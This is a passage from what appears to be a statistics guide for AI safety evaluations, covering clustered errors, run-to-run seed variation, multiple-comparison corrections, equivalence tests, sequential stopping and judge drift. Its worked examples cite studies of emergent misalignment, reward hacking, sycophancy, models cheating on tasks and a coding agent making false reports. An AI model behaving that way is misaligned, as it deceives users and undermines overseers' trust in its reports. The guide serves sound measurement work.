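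Borderline paired results also depend on the choice of test. Kotawala compared two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,042 shared questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Their scores differed by 0.46 percentage points. The chi-squared version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054. These figures imply that only one model was right on about 546 questions, with roughly 296 going to one model and 250 to the other. The two p-values fall on either side of 0.05 but are practically the same evidence. Kotawala calculates that the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap this size with 80% power.

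Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for grouped questions, estimate the variance from how much the group totals differ. They work well with many groups. With five, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 10.2 points, compared with 11.4 from the task differences, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. The clustered interval in the table is therefore much narrower than the t-interval. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts, has similar problems with few prompts.

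Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate the average rate and the variation between prompts together. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the result as partial pooling, a compromise between treating all prompts as identical and analysing each one alone. For example, let the prompts' true rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. A prompt with x cases in k outputs then has an estimated rate of

(α + x)/(α + β + k)

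With an average rate of 10% and ρ = 0.3, α is 0.23 and β is 2.1. A prompt with 12 cases in 20 outputs has an estimated rate of 55%, slightly closer to the average than the observed 60%. A prompt with 1 case in 1 output has an estimated rate of 37%.

A full model also has to estimate α and β. Five prompts provide little information about either, so the results depend heavily on the prior, and a team should repeat the analysis with a different prior.

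Analysing each prompt separately can give very inaccurate estimates when k is small. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt in a fixed set its own beta posterior and combines them. If each prior were uniform and there were no cases in one output from each of 20 prompts, the estimated rate for every prompt, and so the average, would be 1/3, or 33%. A single uniform prior on the pooled rate would give 1/22, or 4.5%. Separate priors for a rare behaviour should therefore put most of their weight near zero.

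### Analysing by question and by draw

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of misalignment caused by the prompt alone, shows how much the grouping can matter in practice. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice and then asked it an unrelated question. In one condition, the advice appeared as earlier answers for the model to continue. In the other, the same text appeared as excerpts from documents. They drew ten separate sets of eight pieces of advice and asked the same 64 questions with each set, for a total of 640 outputs per condition.

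For financial advice, 30.6% of outputs were misaligned in the first condition and 0.6% in the second, a gap of 30.0 points. If all 640 outputs had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 26 to 34 points. But outputs tend to be alike when they answer the same question or follow the same eight examples. Liu and colleagues therefore used a two-way bootstrap, which resamples both the questions and the draws of examples. Their interval runs from 19.8 to 41.1 points, about three times as wide, so the 640 outputs gave only about as much precision as 74 independent ones would have.

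They also averaged the difference over the questions within each draw and applied an exact sign-flip test to the ten averages. All ten were positive, so p was 2/1,024, or 0.00195, the smallest value possible with ten draws. Some of the questions were near-duplicates, so in a further check they grouped the 35 questions furthest from the subject of the advice into 16 families. The gap was 27.9 points, with an interval of 13.1 to 45.4.

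The conclusion holds because the effect is so large. If the gap had been 5 points with the same grouping, an analysis that treated the 640 outputs as independent would have found a significant difference, but the two-way interval would have included zero. Other experiments in the paper used only three draws, too few for a sign-flip test to give a p-value below 0.25, so those results depend more on the variety of questions.

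### Many outputs from one training run

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. A random seed controls the parts of this process that involve chance, such as the order of the examples. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce models whose true rates can differ. A thousand outputs from one fine-tuned model can give a precise estimate of that model's rate, but the model is still a sample of one from those the recipe could produce.

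In *ufakzeka-1*, Teke (2026) trained a small Turkish language model three times with the same recipe and data. On a test of whether the model keeps track of who is who in a conversation, the three runs failed 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. Fisher's test on 3 and 18 gives p = 0.0004. These two models do differ, but their recipes were identical, so a team that had changed the recipe between the runs would have wrongly attributed the difference to that change. The spread between the three runs implies a design effect of about 7, although an estimate from three runs is very uncertain.

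A robotics study had the same problem with far smaller p-values. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, fine-tuned a model that controls a simulated robot arm so that it would hold still when it had no task. They compared it with a control model on 200 shared starting positions, using the exact McNemar test. With the first seed and the instruction "do something", the arm held still in 175 positions with the fine-tuned model but not with the control, and the reverse never happened, which gives p < 10⁻⁵². With the second seed, the two models differed in only two positions and p was 0.5. Across all the inputs without a task, the arm held still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes for one seed, 1% to 57% for another and 25% to 81% for the third. The training almost completely stopped the robot from touching anything in all three runs, so that effect was reliable,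 unlike the effect on holding still.

Larger language models can vary too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with the same configuration. This was more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested. One extra training run overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. However, 100% of the model's reasoning was in Greek in all three runs.

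Run-to-run variation isn't always large. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), rates from five runs trained on different samples of documents varied little compared with the gaps of 30 to 60 points that the paper reports. A team can't know whether its own runs vary this little until it has repeated at least one.

Many studies of fine-tuning have only one run per condition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, once for each of the 104 combinations, and drew ten outputs per prompt. The paper states that its intervals don't cover the full variation between fine-tuning runs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sampled 8 outputs for each of 168 prompts, and reports misalignment in 360 of 1,344 outputs from a model trained on bad medical advice and 464 of 1,344 from one trained on bad financial advice.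 Fisher's test on these totals gives p < 0.0001, but this doesn't establish that financial data is worse, because the test ignores variation between training runs. If retraining with a new seed shifted each rate by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 7.1 points from that source alone, which is close to the observed gap of 7.7 points.

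Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models with two seeds and sampled three outputs from every run on each of 240 prompts. Two models showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. That pattern doesn't prove that the three are unusually sensitive to the seed. If a test has 50% power, exactly one of two runs will be significant half the time even if both runs have the same true effect.

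### Dividing a fixed budget

If new prompts take no extra effort to get and the goal is to estimate the rate over the whole population of prompts, each prompt should be sampled once. With T outputs in total and k per prompt, the variance of the pooled rate is (kB + W)/T, where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance within a prompt. This is smallest at k = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement. Messing tested the rule on a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same budget on new questions and, once those ran out, on new wordings of the instructions.

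Good prompts often cost money, though. If a new prompt costs c_p and an output costs c_o, the best k is

k = √[(c_p/c_o) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose that writing and checking an impossible coding task costs $100 and a run costs $20. With ρ = 0.3, the best k is 3.4. A budget of $4,000 for one version of the agent, with an average rate of 10%, would buy:

| k | Tasks | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
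| 1 | 33 | 33 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 13 | 130 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 6.1 points |

The standard error changes slowly near the best k, so a rough guess at ρ is enough to choose it. A k of 3 to 5 also lets the team estimate ρ from its own data, which is impossible with k = 1. A k of 20 or more makes sense when the team wants to measure the rate on a particular prompt.

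For a fixed set of prompts, extra outputs should go to the prompts whose results vary most. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests running a pilot with a few outputs per prompt, then allocating further outputs in proportion to each prompt's estimated standard deviation. This can fail for rare behaviours. A prompt with a true rate of 5% has a 77% chance of showing no cases in a pilot of five outputs. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would get no further outputs. Adding one imaginary output with the behaviour and one without to every prompt's pilot results prevents estimates of zero.

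Some of the budget may also need to go towards judging the outputs. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items for another 17%. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design that also repeated each call eight times cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

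If the claim is about a training method, adding runs should take priority over adding outputs. Suppose the average rate is 10%, the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, and the team can judge 300 outputs, each from a different prompt. With one training run, the standard error is 5.3 points, and more outputs cannot bring it below 5. Dividing the 300 outputs among three runs lowers it to 3.4 points, and dividing them among ten runs lowers it to 2.3 points.

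A team can compare two methods by treating each run's rate as a single value and calculating how often randomly dividing the runs into two groups would give at least as large a difference. With three runs per method there are C(6,3) = 20 divisions, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, even if every run of one method has a higher rate than every run of the other. With four runs per method, the same result gives 2/70, or 0.029. Three runs per method are enough to reveal a large spread between seeds, but an exact test at the 5% level needs at least four.

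## Published comparisons that rest on few events

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers who independently coded the same papers agreed only moderately, and it covers benchmark papers rather than safety experiments. Arawjo notes that Weave and promptfoo, two industry evaluation tools that many teams use, offered no measure of uncertainty as of September 2026.

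If a paper gives its counts, or percentages from which readers can recover them, readers can run the tests themselves.

### Published counts under Fisher's test

The comparisons below come from Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein, and *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). Each comparison has at least one arm with about ten events or fewer.

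| Source | Comparison | Counts | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Mani | Runs in which one training method reduced sycophancy v runs in which another did | 2 of 20 v 7 of 20 | 0.127 |
| Africa and Mani | Runs in which one method reduced reward hacking v sycophancy | 20 of 20 v 2 of 20 | 0.000000003 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Models that code training made less truthful, among those that medical training did or didn't | 6 of 7 v 1 of 5 | 0.072 |
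| Schreiber and Goldstein | Misaligned answers after training on insecure v secure code | about 60 of 800 v 2 of 800 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| ICLR Blogposts | One model's wrong answers on original v altered maths questions | 12 of 100 v about 895 of 5,000 | about 0.15 |

Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts, using the model's own outputs instead of answers written by people. Africa and Mani trained models to misbehave in four ways, then applied seven consistency methods to them. They recorded whether each training run made the misbehaviour more or less common, so their counts are of training runs, not outputs. Of the seven methods, ACT trains the model to have similar internal states for related prompts, and BCT trains it to give the same answer. Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, and reward hacking means exploiting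 flaws in how a task is scored.

ACT reduced sycophancy in 2 of 20 runs and BCT in 7 of 20, the same counts as the coding agent's false reports. These counts are too close to show that the two methods differ. The finding that ACT suppresses reward hacking but not sycophancy is secure, however. The 20 runs probably come from four models with five seeds each, so they aren't fully independent. But ACT suppressed reward hacking in every run and reduced sycophancy in only two, so the contrast must appear in all four models.

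Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 models, too few to settle much. Six became less truthful both after training on insecure code and after training on reckless medical advice, four did so after neither, and two did so after only one. Schreiber and Goldstein fairly call the pattern suggestive and say it needs a larger study. If one of those last two models had shown the opposite result after code training, the p-value would have been 0.015.

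Their replication of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o is much stronger, even though one of the two models gave only about two misaligned answers. They report that, on the original study's eight questions, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 7.5% of outputs and the one trained on secure code in 0.2%, with about 800 outputs each. Treating those outputs as independent overstates the evidence, but the average alignment score was lower after insecure training on all eight questions. A sign-flip test on the eight differences gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with that many questions.

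The maths comparison re-examines a widely publicised 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They took 100 school maths problems from a public test, made 50 altered versions of each by changing names and numbers, and concluded from this and related tests that language models don't reason formally. Part of their evidence was that most of the 25 models scored lower on the altered versions. A reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts applied Fisher's test to each model and found no significant difference for 21 of them, while three did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better. The model in the table, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, but the first figure is based on only 12 wrong answers.

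Another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' results held up under the same test. When they added irrelevant information to the problems, all 25 models did significantly worse than on the originals.

### Picking the extreme arm

Suppose a team tests six prompt wordings with 20 outputs each, and the true rate is 15% for all six. Each wording has a 6.7% chance of showing the behaviour in 6 or more outputs, but the chance that at least one of the six does is 1 − 0.933⁶, or 34%. There is a 69% chance that at least one wording shows it in 0 or 1 outputs. On average, the highest of the six observed rates is 26% and the lowest is 6%. A write-up that names the best and worst wordings would typically report a fourfold difference between wordings with the same true rate.

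Fisher's test doesn't control the false-positive rate when a team chooses which arms to compare after seeing the counts. If every arm has a true rate of 15%, two arms chosen in advance differ significantly 2.0% of the time, but the highest and lowest of six differ significantly 19% of the time.

Readers of public rankings look at the top and bottom, so they can easily read too much into differences that rest on few events. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In late 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. If each figure came from 500 runs, Astra would have about 4 cases and Sol 5 or 6. The p-value for the difference between them would be at least 0.75, so their order would be uninformative. The difference between Astra's 4 cases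 and Neon's 40 would still be significant after correcting for all 190 pairs of models, provided that runs from the same scenario weren't too alike.

Researchers can also pick extreme prompts, as they did with the eight questions in the original emergent misalignment study. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the gap in average alignment score between the two versions of GPT-4o was 11.7 percentage points on those eight questions but 6.5 on the 48 that the original researchers had fixed in advance.

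The simplest remedy is to draw new outputs from the two wordings that looked most different and test only the new outputs. If both wordings really produce the behaviour at the same rate, the new counts won't tend to repeat the old gap. The chance of a significant difference in the same direction in both samples is then about 19% × 1%, or one in 500. The new sample should be large enough to detect the smallest difference the team cares about, since the first gap is probably exaggerated.

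### "Significant here but not there"

Suppose the behaviour appears in 1 of 20 outputs from a control arm, 7 of 20 from training method A and 6 of 20 from training method B. A differs significantly from the control (p = 0.044), but B doesn't (p = 0.091). A and B differ by only one output, and Fisher's test between them gives p = 1, but a team could easily write that A causes the behaviour and B does not.

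Gelman and Stern (2006) described the error of concluding that two results differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. In one of their examples, two studies estimate an effect at 25 and at 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant.

Africa and Mani's table of results for ACT and BCT could mislead readers about how the two methods compare. They test each method against an even split, in which half the runs would reduce the misbehaviour by chance, and star the significant results. ACT reduced sycophancy in 2 of 20 runs, which has a star (p = 0.0004), and BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which doesn't (p = 0.26). A reader might conclude that ACT makes sycophancy worse and BCT is harmless, but comparing the two methods directly gives p = 0.127, which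 is not significant.

The reverse can also happen. The fourth kind of misbehaviour was reliance on a spurious correlation, such as linking any mention of ambiance in a restaurant review to a particular rating. ACT reduced it in 6 of 20 runs and BCT in 14 of 20. Neither count differs significantly from 10 of 20 (p = 0.115 for both), so neither has a star, but the two counts differ from each other (p = 0.026). This is the smallest p-value of four possible comparisons between ACT and BCT, and multiplying it by four to correct for that gives 0.10. The difference is therefore a reason to collect more data, but it doesn't establish that the methods differ.

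Schreiber and Goldstein classify a model's misalignment as inconsistent if it is significant with one training seed but not the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the average alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 10, dropped by 1.34 with one seed (p = 0.205) and 2.29 with the other (p = 0.010). These p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89. The two drops differ by 0.95 with a standard error of 1.38, which gives p = 0.49. The model's misalignment is classified as inconsistent, but this comparison gives no evidence that the seeds had different effects.

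### A non-significant result is not evidence of equality

If 2 of the 20 outputs in each arm show the behaviour, the observed difference is zero and the p-value is 1, but Newcombe's 95% interval for the true difference runs from −21 to 21 percentage points.

In the maths study, which had only 100 original questions, Fisher's test would detect a fall from 88% to 82% correct well under half the time, so the 21 non-significant results don't show that those 21 models were unaffected. ICLR Blogposts also reports a joint test for a common trend across seven models from different families. It gave p = 0.047 using the largest model in each family and 0.078 using the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline that the separate tests missed.

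This matters more when a non-significant result serves as a safety criterion. To test whether stopping training early prevents emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. They call a saved copy safe if its alignment score does not differ significantly from that of a model trained on secure code. By this rule, the fully trained DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the first seed would be safe (p = 0.205). But its estimated drop is 1.34 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 3.4. That estimate is larger than the 1.02-point drop that counts as misalignment in Qwen3-235B, where the estimate is more precise.

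A model therefore passes more easily when its measurements are noisier, so a team could make any model pass by testing it on fewer prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein also search backwards from the end of training and take the latest copy that passes, which favours copies that passed by luck. Some of the copies they count as safe may well be safe, but showing this would require testing the chosen copies again on new outputs and bounding the remaining difference.

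An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models' rates is small enough to be unimportant. The team decides in advance on δ, the largest difference it would consider unimportant, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the true difference is δ or more, and that it is −δ or less. This procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), gives the same answer as checking whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for safety studies in place of claims of "no significant difference".

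With small samples, the bounds are wide even when the counts are identical:

| Counts | 90% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 v 0 of 20 | −12 to 12 points |
| 2 of 20 v 2 of 20 | −17 to 17 points |
| 20 of 200 v 20 of 200 | −5 to 5 points |

No result from 20 outputs per arm can show that two rare rates are within 5 points of each other. If both true rates are 10%, showing this with 80% power takes about

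n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 617 outputs per arm

A team that only needs to rule out an increase can run just one of the two tests, which requires about 445 outputs per arm because 0.842 replaces 1.282 in the formula.

### Adding outputs until p falls below 0.05

A team with a p-value of 0.09 will be tempted to sample a few more outputs and test again. If it would have stopped at 0.04, the p-value it finally reports is too low, because each extra test was another chance to get a significant result by luck.

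The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a rare behaviour. Suppose a team alternates between two identical versions of an agent. Each new case of the behaviour is equally likely to come from either version, like a coin toss. After every case, the team computes a two-sided p-value for the split and stops if it is at or below 0.05. The earliest it can stop is at 6–0, which has a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. The next splits at which it can stop are 8–1, 10–2, 12–3, 13–4 and 15–5.

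| Total cases so far | Chance that the team has declared a difference |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 5.5% |
| 12 | 7.1% |
| 15 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 10.7% |

A team that waits for 20 cases and tests once has a false positive rate of 4.1%. If it instead tests after every case and keeps collecting cases until it finds a difference, it is certain to declare one eventually, even if none exists.

Sequential designs allow early stopping without this increase in false positives. The simplest design divides the 5% false positive rate between the planned tests. A team might test at 20 outputs per arm and again at 40, using a threshold of 0.025 each time. It could stop at 20 if the counts were 0 and 6 (p = 0.020), but not if they were 0 and 5. Its overall false positive rate would be at most 5%.

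Another design lets the team check after every case. Before starting, the team states an alternative hypothesis, for example that the retrained version shows the behaviour at four times the standard version's rate. Under that hypothesis, 80% of cases come from the retrained version, compared with 50% if the two rates are equal. The team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each case from the retrained version and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for each case from the standard version, and declares an increase if the score reaches 20.

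If the versions are identical, the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem about such processes limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most 1/20, however long the team continues. However, the team needs a more lopsided result than it might with a one-sided test planned for a fixed number of cases. It can stop at 7–0, 9–1 or 11–2, while the fixed test could be significant at 5–0. The coding agent's counts of 2 and 7 give a score of only 4.3, but the team could keep sampling without invalidating the test.

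### Correcting for several comparisons

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of arms. Six arms make 15 pairs. Arawjo describes a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, m, so that the chance of any false positive among them is at most 5%. The table shows what the corrected threshold requires when each arm has 20 outputs and one arm has no cases.

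| Comparisons | Threshold | Cases needed in the other arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | 0.05 | 5 |
| 5, each of five arms against a control | 0.01 | 7 |
| 15, all pairs of six arms | 0.0033 | 8 |
| 28 | 0.0018 | 9 |
| 190, all pairs of 20 arms | 0.00026 | 11 |

Declaring the important comparisons in advance therefore preserves a lot of statistical power. Researchers can make the declaration credible by preregistering it, which means depositing a dated plan before they collect data. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) preregistered all 17 of its experiments. In one of them, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a teammate's accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Preregistration prevents a team from choosing its comparison afterwards, but each of 17 planned comparisons could still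 show a difference by chance.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives a weaker guarantee that, on average, no more than 5% of the differences it declares will be false. It finds the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is at or below 0.05 × i/m, and declares the results with the i smallest p-values significant.

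Africa and Mani used the strictest of these corrections. They tested seven consistency methods on four kinds of misbehaviour, so their threshold for each of the 28 tests was 0.05/28 = 0.00179. Two methods each reduced reward hacking in 74% of runs (p = 0.019), which matches 20 of 27 runs. Meeting the threshold would have required 22 of 27, so Africa and Mani describe the results as consistent in direction but not significant. The results would not have been significant under Holm's method either. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, they would have been significant if at least 11 of the 28 p-values were 0.019 or lower, and the paper's text mentions nine.

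Schreiber and Goldstein applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 23 tests, one for each combination of model and seed. They report that their seven detections of misalignment fell to six, or to five when they compared the share of misaligned outputs instead of average scores. Their published p-values don't support this. Six are below 0.001 and the seventh is 0.010, which is under the method's limit of 0.05 × 7/23 = 0.0152, so all seven should remain significant. Holm's method would keep only six, since its limit for the seventh is 0.05/17 = 0.0029. The discrepancy doesn't affect their main conclusion, because both seeds of the two consistently misaligned models have p-values below 0.001.

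Two samples of 20 outputs with 4 or fewer cases in total can never differ significantly, so a correction for multiple comparisons can leave them out. Robert Tarone showed how to do this in 1990. Suppose a team checks two models for ten behaviours, of which seven have 4 or fewer cases in total and three have at least 7. The team can divide 0.05 by three instead of ten, which gives a threshold of 0.0167. A split of 0–7 (p = 0.008) is then significant, though it would not be under an ordinary Bonferroni correction. The team must exclude comparisons based on their total counts, not on how the cases are split between the models.

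### Requiring a minimum effect

In large samples, by contrast, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from a training dataset whether a model would develop any of 16 failure modes. They first had to decide when a failure mode had really become more common. For each failure mode, they asked 200 multiple-choice questions and sampled 20 outputs per question, which gave 4,000 outputs before training and 4,000 after.

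They counted an increase only if it passed two tests. It had to be significant at the 5% level in a paired test across the 200 questions, and it had to exceed a floor specific to the model and failure mode:

floor = μ + Kσ

Chen and colleagues set the floor by training each model on six harmless datasets, such as questions about astronomy or music theory. The change in the failure mode after this training has mean μ and standard deviation σ. They chose the multiplier K for each model so that at most 5% of harmless training runs held back from the calculation would pass both tests. Using further cross-validation, they estimated the rule's false positive rate at 0.76%, or about 8 false alarms in 1,000 comparisons. The significance test alone would allow 50.

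Any further training changes a model a little, and a test with enough outputs will find that change. No correction for multiple comparisons can address this problem. The floor addresses it by comparing the change with the effect of harmless training, which shows whether the particular dataset mattered. But the floor can be too low. Some models hardly changed after harmless training, so their floors were close to zero, and 15% of the increases counted for datasets other than the harmless ones were smaller than 1 percentage point. When Chen and colleagues also required an increase of at least 2 points, the number of positive results in their test set fell from 95 to 81 out of 426, and their forecasts became slightly more accurate.

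With 20 outputs per arm, requiring a minimum gap of a few points would make no difference, because Fisher's test never gives a significant result for a gap below 25 points. But the control trained on harmless data is useful at any sample size. A team that retrains its coding agent could retrain another copy on harmless data and compare the two, which would show whether any increase in false reports comes from the data or from retraining in general.

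### The case against strict correction

A correction that prevents false alarms also makes real differences harder to detect. With true rates of 10% and 35% and 20 outputs per arm, Fisher's test has 36% power at a threshold of 0.05, but would have 4.5% at Africa and Mani's threshold of 0.00179. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many outputs at their threshold as at 0.05.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this is the wrong trade-off for safety research. They study whether AI systems make people more capable of causing serious harm, and consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want lenient corrections, and warn that strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". They ask researchers to publish corrected and uncorrected p-values with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and to plan for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would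 be a safety concern. Arawjo also objects to Bonferroni, because comparisons are strongly related when all models answer the same items, which makes the correction stricter than it needs to be.

The argument is convincing for screening, where a false alarm leads only to another test, but weaker for published claims. A paper that reports the one significant result from 28 uncorrected tests may send other researchers after an effect that doesn't exist. Applying the same leniency to a claimed safety improvement would make an ineffective fix look effective. The asymmetry that Vaccaro and colleagues describe is then reversed, because the dangerous error is to declare a difference that isn't there.

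A team can get most of the benefits of both finding real differences and limiting false positives by screening behaviours first and then retesting some of them on new outputs. For example, it might screen ten behaviours using 20 outputs from each model, then retest each one that has an uncorrected p-value below 0.2 using 50 new outputs from each model. If the two models are identical, at most two of the ten behaviours would be retested on average. The team would correct only for the number of behaviours it retests. For one behaviour with true rates of 10% and 35%, the retest has about 80% power before correction, though the screening would still miss some real differences. The team should publish the counts for all ten behaviours, including those it dropped.

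## Re-measurements and lost procedures

A p-value, whether or not it is corrected for multiple comparisons, accounts only for chance variation in the models' outputs. The calculation assumes that the team ran and judged both arms in the same way. If one judge read the standard agent's logs and another read the retrained agent's, Fisher's test still gives 0.127 for counts of 2 and 7, although the whole difference might come from the judges.

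A little algebra shows which judging errors matter. Let s be the share of real cases that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. At a true rate of p, the expected share of flagged outputs is

reported rate = s p + f (1 − p)

If s and f are the same in both arms, the expected gap between the reported rates is (s − f)(p₁ − p₂). A judge with s = 90% and f = 5% would shrink a true gap of 25 points to about 21, but it would not create a gap between identical models.

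Judging errors that differ between the arms can create a apparent difference where there is none. Suppose both versions of the coding agent have a true rate of 10% and the judge catches every real case. Retraining has made the agent write more confidently, and the judge wrongly flags 11% of the retrained version's harmless reports and none of the standard version's. The reported rates are then 10% for the standard version and about 20% for the retrained one. Drawing more outputs, the usual remedy for a noisy comparison, makes this mistake more likely. Fisher's test would find a significant difference 7% of the time with 20 outputs per arm, about 80% of the time with 219, and over 99% of the time with 500.

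### A gap that vanished when both arms ran together

Something similar happened in the work behind de la Fuente and Conmy's *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on examples of the responses it should give. De la Fuente and Conmy compared several ways of fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-32B, to behave well. They measured how often each version misbehaved in two simulated agent scenarios, labelled murder and exfiltration, using 300 outputs per version in each scenario.

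In one comparison by de la Fuente and Conmy, the rates of two arms appeared to differ by 8.3 percentage points. When they measured both arms together, the gap was 0.2 points. They don't give the counts behind either figure, but with 300 outputs per arm, an 8.3-point gap is 25 cases, which has a chi-squared p-value of about 0.04 at most, whatever the rates are. For 10 cases against 35, the p-value is 0.0001. Some of the fall may be chance, but they attribute such gaps to drift between batches and warn that this drift can be large relative to the differences between training methods.

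In a validation check, they also found that GPT-4.1, the judge in an earlier version of their pipeline, flagged about twice as many outputs for murder as it should have. The excess differed between arms, which is the harmful kind of error described above, so they discarded those labels and reported only rates from a different judge.

Their safeguards would suit almost any comparison of this type. They use the same judging pipeline for every reported murder rate, with the judge model at temperature zero. Where possible, they run the arms they want to compare in a single session. Otherwise, they measure the original, untrained model again in each batch and combine batches only if that baseline agrees with earlier ones. In one batch, the original model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, was too low at 69.2%, so they used that batch only for comparisons within it.

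The pipeline also reports no rate if any call to the judge model fails. Otherwise, the code could easily count a missing label as a "no" by accident. If the retrained coding agent made 7 false reports and the judge timed out on the 4 longest of those logs, the team would then record 3 of 20 instead of 7.

A fresh baseline is a weaker safeguard than running both arms together. If a team measures arm A in one batch and arm B in another, then subtracts each batch's baseline rate before comparing them, the result depends on four measured rates instead of two. Its variance is twice as large if the rates are similar. Matching the precision of a joint measurement then takes twice as many outputs in each of four groups, or four times as many in total. Subtracting the baselines also corrects for drift only if the drift moved every arm by the same amount, which was untrue of the GPT-4.1 judge. With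 20 outputs, a baseline check will miss all but the largest shifts.

Excluding unanswered questions can hide a real difference between models. After one type of training, de la Fuente and Conmy's model gave a final answer to about 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with about 98% for the original model. With unanswered questions counted as wrong, the trained model scored 50.5% and the original roughly 70%. If they had dropped the unanswered questions, both models would have scored about 71%, and the training would have seemed to do no damage. But the trained model tended to leave the harder questions unfinished, and the original model still did better on the questions that the trained model finished.

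### Two judges on the same responses

Larsen had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 responses from two of the models in the study, so any disagreement between their labels comes from the judging. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels.

| Label | Llama judge | Claude judge | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.0% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| Partial answer | 7.4% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
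| Full compliance | 5.6% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Most of the responses on which the two judges agree are refusals, which are common. Full compliance is the rare behaviour that safety studies are meant to measure, and the Claude judge reported it about one and a half times as often as the Llama judge. Of the 2,915 responses that the Claude judge labelled as full compliance, the Llama judge gave the same label to only 1,417, or 49%. If a team sampled the same model in both arms, with about 1,400 outputs per arm, and used a different judge for each, it would usually find a significant difference between the arms.

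Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for common labels. It takes the agreement that two judges would reach by assigning labels at random, each with its own overall frequencies, and reports how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered. Random labelling would have given 71.2% here, so

κ = (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) = 0.62

Researchers conventionally call this level of agreement "substantial". For a rare behaviour, publishing the full table of one judge's labels against the other's is more informative.

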